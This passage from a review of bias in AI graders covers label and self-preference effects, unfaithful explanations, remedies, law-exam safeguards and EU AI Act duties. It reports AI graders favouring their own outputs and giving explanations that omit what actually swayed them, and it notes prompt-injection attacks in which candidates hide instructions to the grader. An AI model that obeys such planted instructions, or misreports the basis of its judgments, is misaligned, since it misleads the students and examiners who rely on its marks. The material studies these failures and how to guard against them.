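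Adding labels changed the verdicts. Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary in 54% of pairs without labels, 100% with the "correct" labels and 96% with the badge. But it also chose the first summary in 80% of pairs when the labels were reversed, and Mistral-7B chose it every time with both the "correct" and the reversed labels. If the graders had simply preferred one kind of author, reversing the labels should have reversed their choices. The verdicts therefore depended on whether labels were present, but may not have depended on what the labels meant.

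The models first gave verdicts with the labels reversed. When the researchers then revealed the correct labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may reflect a general tendency to back down when new information seems to contradict an answer.

The evidence about explanations is harder to interpret. When the verdict stayed the same, the paper reports a change in the explanations of 0.75 to 0.81 on this scale:

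distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when the representations point in the same direction. A distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, a model can reword an explanation without changing the reason in it, so a better test would have people compare the reasons.

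Tapwal and colleagues also had graders write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone. With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the correct labels appeared. However, the graders also called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie. This was mostly the right answer, since two people who checked 100 pairs called more than 90 of them ties. The procedure still needs a second test, on pairs where one summary is clearly better.

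### The same verdict for different reasons

A grader's explanation can also differ from an expert's even when the two agree on the verdict. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether medical answers left out information patients need, then compared the models' explanations with clinicians' annotations.

A clinician and a model both graded an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician noted that it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's output listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe. Across 8,725 answers that both clinician and model graded "incomplete", the main concerns were the same in 24.6%, partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%.

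These figures have several possible explanations. The graders were poor at the task, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66 (0.5 is chance), so many of the shared verdicts may be coincidences. Two clinicians might also name different omissions in the same answer, so it is hard to judge how low 24.6% is without a comparison between clinicians. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also did the matching. Its prompt contained examples that two of the researchers had labelled, but checking its matches against human labels would make the percentages more convincing.

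The study also doesn't show that the explanations were false. The model may have marked the answer down because it lacked advice on when to stop. In legal terms, that would be a permitted consideration that the clinician weighed less heavily. Agreement on verdicts, which is how most developers check their graders, is therefore weak evidence that the grader and the expert apply the same standard.

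Conversely, two graders can give the same reason but different marks, so an explanation can identify the right fault without accounting for the number of marks lost. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a human examiner and Claude Opus 4.6 both noted that a Thai bar exam answer did not cite the decisive provision, but the examiner gave it 1.0 and Claude gave it 5.5. Two other examiners gave 7.0 and 8.0, so Claude's mark was within the human range, and the disagreement was largely about how much weight to give the omission. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two mathematics answers for which a grader named the student's key error but still gave a higher score than the experts.

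### What a quotation can prove

Nagl proposes that an AI grader give a verdict and a quoted passage for every criterion, which is more than German law requires. Suppose a grader decides that the Corn Laws essay meets the criterion for specific evidence and quotes a sentence about wheat prices in 1845. Software can check that the sentence is in the essay, and a teacher can judge whether it counts as specific evidence. If it doesn't, the teacher can correct the mark without knowing how the model works.

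As Nagl points out, quoting a passage doesn't show that the criterion is met. It also doesn't show that the grader relied on the passage. An essay's tidy headings, for example, could lead the grader to mark the criterion as met and then find a suitable sentence to quote. When the grader marks a criterion as not met, there may be nothing to quote, but the student can still contest the verdict by pointing to a passage the grader overlooked.

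A tester can check for reliance by deleting the passage and grading the essay again. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did something similar with transcripts of mathematics lessons, which models scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They asked language models to list the ten sentences that most influenced the score, then removed those sentences one at a time. The removals had a limited and inconsistent effect on the scores. Removing sentences chosen by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, typically moved scores more. SHAP has an advantage in this test because it is designed to measure those contributions.

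A small effect doesn't prove that the listed sentences were irrelevant. The transcripts are long, and a teacher who asks good questions throughout a lesson would still deserve a high score if ten sentences were deleted from the transcript. Similarly, an essay with three good pieces of evidence may meet the criterion without the one the grader quoted, so the tester should also try deleting all the evidence, as in the second arm of the perturbation test. Bueno and colleagues used separate prompts to get the lists and the scores, so the lists were not explanations the models gave while scoring.

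### A true reason may not be enough

Even an accurate explanation may not help someone change the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied denied requests where fixed rules made the decision and a language model only wrote the explanation. Because the rules are known exactly, a program can check whether acting on the explanation could change the result.

In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and already owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model's explanation correctly cites the assets but omits the home, so if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be denied again. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, mostly in cases with several, 37% would have left the applicant facing another denial after fixing the stated problem. In cases with multiple reasons, the strongest models'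 explanations allowed a successful change 92% to 99% of the time.

The same problem can arise with a total mark. Suppose an essay loses four marks for evidence and five for accuracy, and ends up six marks short of a pass. An explanation that mentions only the evidence is true, but a student who wins back all four marks will still fail. To decide whether an appeal is worthwhile, the student needs to know every deduction and its size. Grading each criterion separately gives the student this information if the school discloses all the marks.

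### What a decision record must preserve

Brandes proposes ten questions that a record of any contested decision should answer. A reader should be able to use the record to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. For a mark on an essay, the answers might be:

| Question | Possible answer for an essay |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim? | The essay meets the criterion for evidence |
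| Why was the claim unsettled? | Two gradings gave different verdicts |
| On what material did the decision rest? | The exact text the grader received |
| Who or what decided? | The model version and the teacher who approved the mark |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The rubric version, with a verdict and passage for each criterion |
| What resulted, and where does it apply? | A mark for this essay in this course |
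| What does the result not establish? | The student's general ability in history |
| What must stay true? | The official answer contains no error |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the saved prompt and settings, though the mark may vary |
| How can someone challenge it? | A request to the teacher within two weeks |

Brandes distinguishes four properties of such a record: its form, its specificity, its truth, and whether the decision it records was right. Software can check that the form is complete and consistent, but a reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. The record's truth depends on what happened. A true and specific record of a wrong decision is still useful because it lets someone find the mistake.

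To show the limits of automatic checks, Brandes took a fictional record of a decision that people had disagreed on and rewrote it to make the decision look unanimous. The false record passed every check. A grader's explanation could also pass them if it attributed a higher mark to the evidence when the headings had caused it.

Requiring an explanation also doesn't ensure a useful one. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms explained restrictions on content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One had only the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the count is approximate. The proposal still needs a trial with people who use such records to contest decisions.

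For an AI grader, the most useful part of the record may be the exact input. If the log shows that the grader received no name, the name itself can't have affected the score, though dialect or other clues might have. No name-swap experiment can prove something that strong. A saved prompt also lets a tester repeat the grading with one feature changed, if the same model version is still available. But Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logging can bury the relevant facts and raise privacy problems.

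### Explanations and experiments compared

An experiment can detect and measure an influence that the grader never mentions, but only if someone thinks to test for it. *The Silent Judge* found the effect of the dates because it deliberately varied them. Finding an effect also doesn't explain why the feature mattered. If deleting a paragraph lowers the mark, the grader may have valued the evidence in it or preferred a longer essay.

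An explanation can suggest what to test. Gemma's and Qwen's remarks about dates would have led a careful reader to the right experiment. Explanations can also indicate how a grader reads a criterion. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) examined graders that scored how faithful interpretations were to people's statements. The graders marked down some inferences that human raters accepted, often with the explanation that the information was "not explicitly stated". This suggests that they treated "faithful" as "close to the original wording". A tester who only added or removed features might take much longer to think of this possibility.

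The explanation alone can't confirm the suggestion, but the tester can rewrite the criterion to allow reasonable inferences and grade the same interpretations again. If the low scores rise while scores for unsupported interpretations stay low, the narrow reading probably caused the original low scores.

A reader can find some errors in a grader's explanation without running an experiment. If the grader deducts marks because the essay "never names the prime minister", and the essay names Peel in its second paragraph, the stated reason is false. The school should review the mark on appeal, whether that mistake or something else lowered the score. But an explanation with no visible errors doesn't show that the grader is unbiased, because the 3,400 explanations in *The Silent Judge* contained no sign of the labels.

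## What makes a grader rely less on irrelevant features?

When a court finds that an official relied on something improper, it usually sets the decision aside and sends the matter back for the official to decide again without the improper factor. Nagl notes that in German exams, supplying better written reasons cannot replace this reconsideration. But an examiner who was swayed by a candidate's name still knows the name when deciding again, which weakens the remedy.

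A school that uses an AI grader can hide the irrelevant feature and grade the script again. To keep everyone on the same scale, it should regrade every script that had the feature, not only the one whose author complained. It should also grade each script several times, because a single regrade may differ from the first mark by chance.

Regrading corrects past marks, while other remedies try to make the grader rely less on the irrelevant feature. Most studies of these other remedies measure how well the grader agrees with people, not how much it relies on the feature. Reducing reliance can also reduce agreement. For example, if the people who supplied the comparison marks also like headings, a grader that stops rewarding headings will agree with them less.

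### Hiding the feature

Removing the author's name is easy, but it leaves dialect and other clues about the author in place. It also doesn't remove any preference the grader has for something in the answer itself.

Formatting is harder to hide. A program can easily delete Markdown symbols, but some traces may survive, because a bulleted list without its bullets is still a series of fragments. Removing formatting can also make a table unreadable or break computer programs that depend on indentation. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before grading, but *Judging the Judges* didn't test this.

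The conflict is sharpest when the rubric has a criterion for clarity. Suppose the Corn Laws rubric gave 2 of its 20 marks for clear organisation. Headings would be relevant to those two marks and irrelevant to the other 18. The school could have the grader mark accuracy, argument and evidence from a plain version and mark organisation from the original:

total = content marks (plain version) + organisation marks (original version).

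Headings could then affect at most two marks, apart from the effect of any content lost in stripping them. This requires a second request for each essay.

### Telling the grader to ignore it

An instruction such as "ignore formatting" is easy to add, but a model may not follow it. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, warnings against bias often failed once the prompts became realistic. Soumik suggests telling the grader to disregard formatting as an alternative to stripping it, but again does not test the suggestion.

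The instruction is still worth adding because it forbids the grader from considering formatting, which was otherwise optional. A tester should look for effects in both directions, since a grader told to ignore length might start marking long answers down.

### Soumik's trial of nine strategies

Soumik compared a short prompt with no remedy to eight other strategies, including grading in both orders, taking a majority vote, scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step and supplying a reference answer. The table shows how often five graders matched human votes on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The last column is for the strategy that combines reasoning, criteria and both orders.

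| Grader | Short prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Llama's gain of 4.5 points is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for the 20 comparisons in the table. No strategy produced a significant gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the trial was probably too small to detect gains of less than four or five points. The combined strategy needs two requests per pair.

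Claude's gain in agreement under the combined strategy did not come from relying less on formatting. On pairs that differed only in layout, its bias score in favour of Markdown was 0.68 with the short prompt and 0.73 with the combined strategy. Reasoning alone lowered the score to 0.49, but agreement rose by less. The combined strategy also shifted four of the five graders' preferences towards longer answers. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to 0.28.

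A grader's agreement with human votes can rise for reasons unrelated to bias. Claude called 98 of the 400 pairs a tie with the short prompt, but only 14 when it reasoned. People called 97 of the pairs a tie, so Claude got at least 83 of those wrong when it reasoned. Its overall agreement still rose because it matched more of the votes in which people had a preference.

Soumik's results on LLMBar are better evidence about reliance. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, while the other is superficially appealing. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on 200 of these pairs from 74% to 87%. Grading in both orders lowered all five graders' accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Conflicting verdicts count as ties, which are always wrong in LLMBar. Counting them this way can therefore help when answers are close but do harm when one is clearly better.

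### Reference answers and separate criteria

Given Lin's results, supplying an official answer is one of the better-supported ways to improve a grader. Nagl's survey describes a similar result for German law exams. A marking scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human markers more than a sample solution did, and both together raised it most, but the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. A reference gives the grader something concrete to check, which may reduce the influence of length or tone on the score, but these figures don't measure that.

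A grader that relies on a single reference answer can also mark down defensible alternatives. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped to build, the grader compares each solution with a reference. The grader disagreed with human markers most about presentation and about results the writer had reached by a different route. A school that supplies a reference should therefore tell the grader which alternatives deserve credit.

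Grading one criterion at a time prevents the spillover between criteria described earlier. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, separate requests cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as sending the whole rubric at once. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them, but both formats produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison.

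Scoring criteria separately helps only if those scores determine the result. In Soumik's trial, the grader scored five criteria but then gave its own verdict, which it could base on anything, and agreement changed by no more than 2.2 points. Nagl recommends that a program add up the marks, partly because models make arithmetic mistakes. Adding them this way also means that headings can affect the total only through the mark for a criterion.

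### Mixed panels

A panel of graders can outvote a bias that only one member has, but it can strengthen one that they share. Suppose three graders each compare a Markdown answer with an equally good plain one, and their verdicts are independent. If one grader prefers Markdown 85% of the time and the other two choose at random, the majority prefers Markdown in

0.5² + 2 × 0.5² × 0.85 = 67.5%

of comparisons. If all three prefer it 85% of the time, the majority does so in

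0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 94%.

Four of Soumik's five graders strongly or moderately favoured Markdown, so a panel of those models would probably favour it too.

Majority voting is better suited to reducing self-preference because each model is biased toward different answers. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five graders, the largest from each of five model families. The table gives the self-preference ratios for the coding tests.

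| Writer of the failed programs | Ratio when the writer grades | Ratio when the panel grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

All the reductions are statistically significant, but Qwen's small increase is not. On IFEval, where self-preference was already low, the panel made no significant difference for any of the five.

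GPT-5's favouritism alone can't explain the remaining ratio of 4.2, because GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. At least two other models had to miss the same failure. This suggests that GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, or that the models tend to miss the same kinds of mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch found strong evidence of shared mistakes. They took the texts that their specialised classifier misrated most confidently and checked how three language models had rated them. The models repeated the classifier's wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. No panel that took the median rating was significantly more accurate than its best member. A school that pays for five graders may therefore reduce self-preference without getting more accurate marks.

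### Training on matched pairs

Developers can train a grader on pairs of answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature. Most of this work concerns reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes training that needed few examples for each bias, with 1,000 rewritten answers to correct for length and 750 each for structure and jargon.

Training a grader to rely less on irrelevant features needs two kinds of answer pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses some pairs that differ in a relevant quality, with the better answer marked as the winner, and others marked as ties. One way to make a tie is to take two answers to the same question and attach them to an unrelated one. Neither answer addresses the new question, so training on the tie teaches the model not to prefer an answer just because it has bullet points.

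The measured gains from training on matched pairs are modest. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained five reward models this way. Average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark designed to expose such biases, rose from 52.5% to 54.5%, and one model got slightly worse.

Their own method did better without retraining the model. A reward model's last step is

score = w · h + b,

where h is a list of numbers that represents the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers estimated the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature such as length increases. They then changed the weights to

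w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. For instance, if w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 0), then w′ is (0, 1), so the first number no longer affects the score. The researchers chose λ separately for each feature, limiting how much accuracy could fall on ordinary pairs. With several features corrected at once, average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard reached 60.8%. Models trained with one of the edited graders also became less wordy and less flattering, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers as similar in quality.

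A benchmark built from conflicts between style and quality comes closer to testing reliance than agreement on ordinary pairs does, but a grader that had learned to dislike headings could also score well on it. Editing out a grader's internal direction for length may also remove some of the credit it gives for evidence. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report no such loss after suppressing the units, under 2% of the model's total, whose activity tracked irrelevant features.

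Corrections for length alone have had worse side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two such corrections weakened the link between length and score but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can push the models being trained towards another.

All these methods require access to the model's weights.

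### Correcting the scores afterwards

Anyone with the scores can apply a statistical correction, such as the regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Feuer and colleagues proposed a different kind of correction in March 2026, called bias-bounded evaluation. It doesn't estimate which marks are too high. It limits how far an irrelevant change can move the final scores:

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

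D is a batch of answers, and D′ is the same batch after an irrelevant edit to one of them. M(D) and M(D′) are their corrected scores, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists of scores. If τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, a randomly chosen edit has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than 0.5 in total.

The method has three steps:

1. Make many irrelevant edits and measure the typical change in the scores, Δ. (This is the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight.)
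2. Pull every score s towards a central value μ, so that it becomes αs + (1 − α)μ.
3. Add a little random noise.

The guarantee requires τ to be greater than αΔ√(2/δ). Suppose reformatting typically moves a score by 0.2 points. With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, α must be below 0.5 / (0.2 × 14.1), or about 0.177. If the school chooses 0.17 and a centre of 7, essays that scored 6 and 8 now score 6.83 and 7.17, before noise is added.

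In Feuer and colleagues' formula, moving the scores closer together makes the guarantee possible for a sensitive grader. The maximum noise the formula permits falls as sensitivity rises, and the guarantee holds with almost no noise. However, Feuer and colleagues describe the noise, calibrated to the measured sensitivity, as what mitigates the bias.

This limits the method's practical value. In the example, the effect of reformatting falls from 0.2 points to 0.034, but the gap between the essays also falls, from 2 points to 0.34, so reformatting is still worth a tenth of the gap. If the school adjusts the pass mark in the same way, adding headings will lift the same students above it as before, apart from the effect of the noise. The guarantee therefore limits the size of an error in marks, but an error within that limit can still be material.

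In tests with four graders, the corrected scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The researchers present this as a sign that the method preserves useful information. It probably does, but it would also preserve any bias in the original rankings.

The guarantee also assumes that the edits leave the relevant content alone and that the measured sensitivity is accurate, though a small sample of edits could underestimate it. It applies only to the batch and the kinds of edit that the tester used. It covers an unknown bias only if that bias affects scores no more than the measured ones do, and nobody can know this without measuring it. If the school tested headings but dialect changes scores three times as much, the guarantee does not cover dialect. The guarantee also does not show whether the marks are correct.

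### Safeguards for law exams

In October 2026 Nagl proposed combining seven safeguards for AI grading of law exams:

1. **A rubric for the specific task.** The examiner writes or reviews it and sets the weights. If a criterion changes during marking, every script is due a regrade on that criterion.
2. **Quotations.** A program checks the passages that the grader quotes. A false quotation counts as a fault in the system and never costs the candidate marks.
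3. **Probes.** Before the exam, the tester grades answers whose correct treatment is known.
4. **Repeated runs.** These show how much marks vary with the run, the rubric version and the choice of grader.
5. **Independent human marks.** The school compares the grader with people who have not seen its marks, and does so again whenever the model changes.
6. **An examiner who reads every script.** The grader proposes a mark and flags doubtful cases, but the examiner decides.
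7. **Records.** The school keeps the rubric and model versions, the prompts, the proposed mark and each human change.

The probes are the most direct check on irrelevant features, and they have the two parts of a perturbation test. Padding must not raise the mark and a faithful paraphrase must not change it, but deleting a decisive argument must lower it. Nagl adds an attack in which a candidate hides an instruction to the grader in the answer, which testing on ordinary essays wouldn't cover. In one study he cites, such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. The comparison with human marks needs repeating because an update can change how severely a grader marks, in one case by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

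Having an examiner read every script loses much of the time that an AI grader could save. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to mark about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human marking. The proposed mark may also sway the examiner, so Nagl recommends that examiners form a view of the script before looking at the mark. Nobody has tested whether examiners catch a confident but wrong proposal, or tested the seven safeguards together. In his view, current evidence supports using AI graders for practice feedback and benchmarks, and as assistants in exams that count.

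### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Nagl reports that the resulting duties now apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them. They fall on two groups:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| The provider, which supplies the system | Manage risks, control data quality, document and log the system, allow human oversight, and ensure accuracy and resistance to manipulation |
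| The deployer, such as a university | Assign competent people with authority to overrule the system, keep its logs, and tell candidates that it is in use |

A public university must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and a candidate may demand an explanation of its role in a decision. The Act exempts systems built solely for research. It may also exempt some that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but Nagl thinks a system that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify.

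As Nagl summarises them, the duties set no limit on how much headings or length may change a mark. A provider could use perturbation tests as evidence of accuracy and robustness, but it would have to decide for itself which features to test and how large an effect is acceptable.

EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences, subject to exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. To avoid the restriction, a university would need an examiner to review the grader's marks in substance, not just sign them off.
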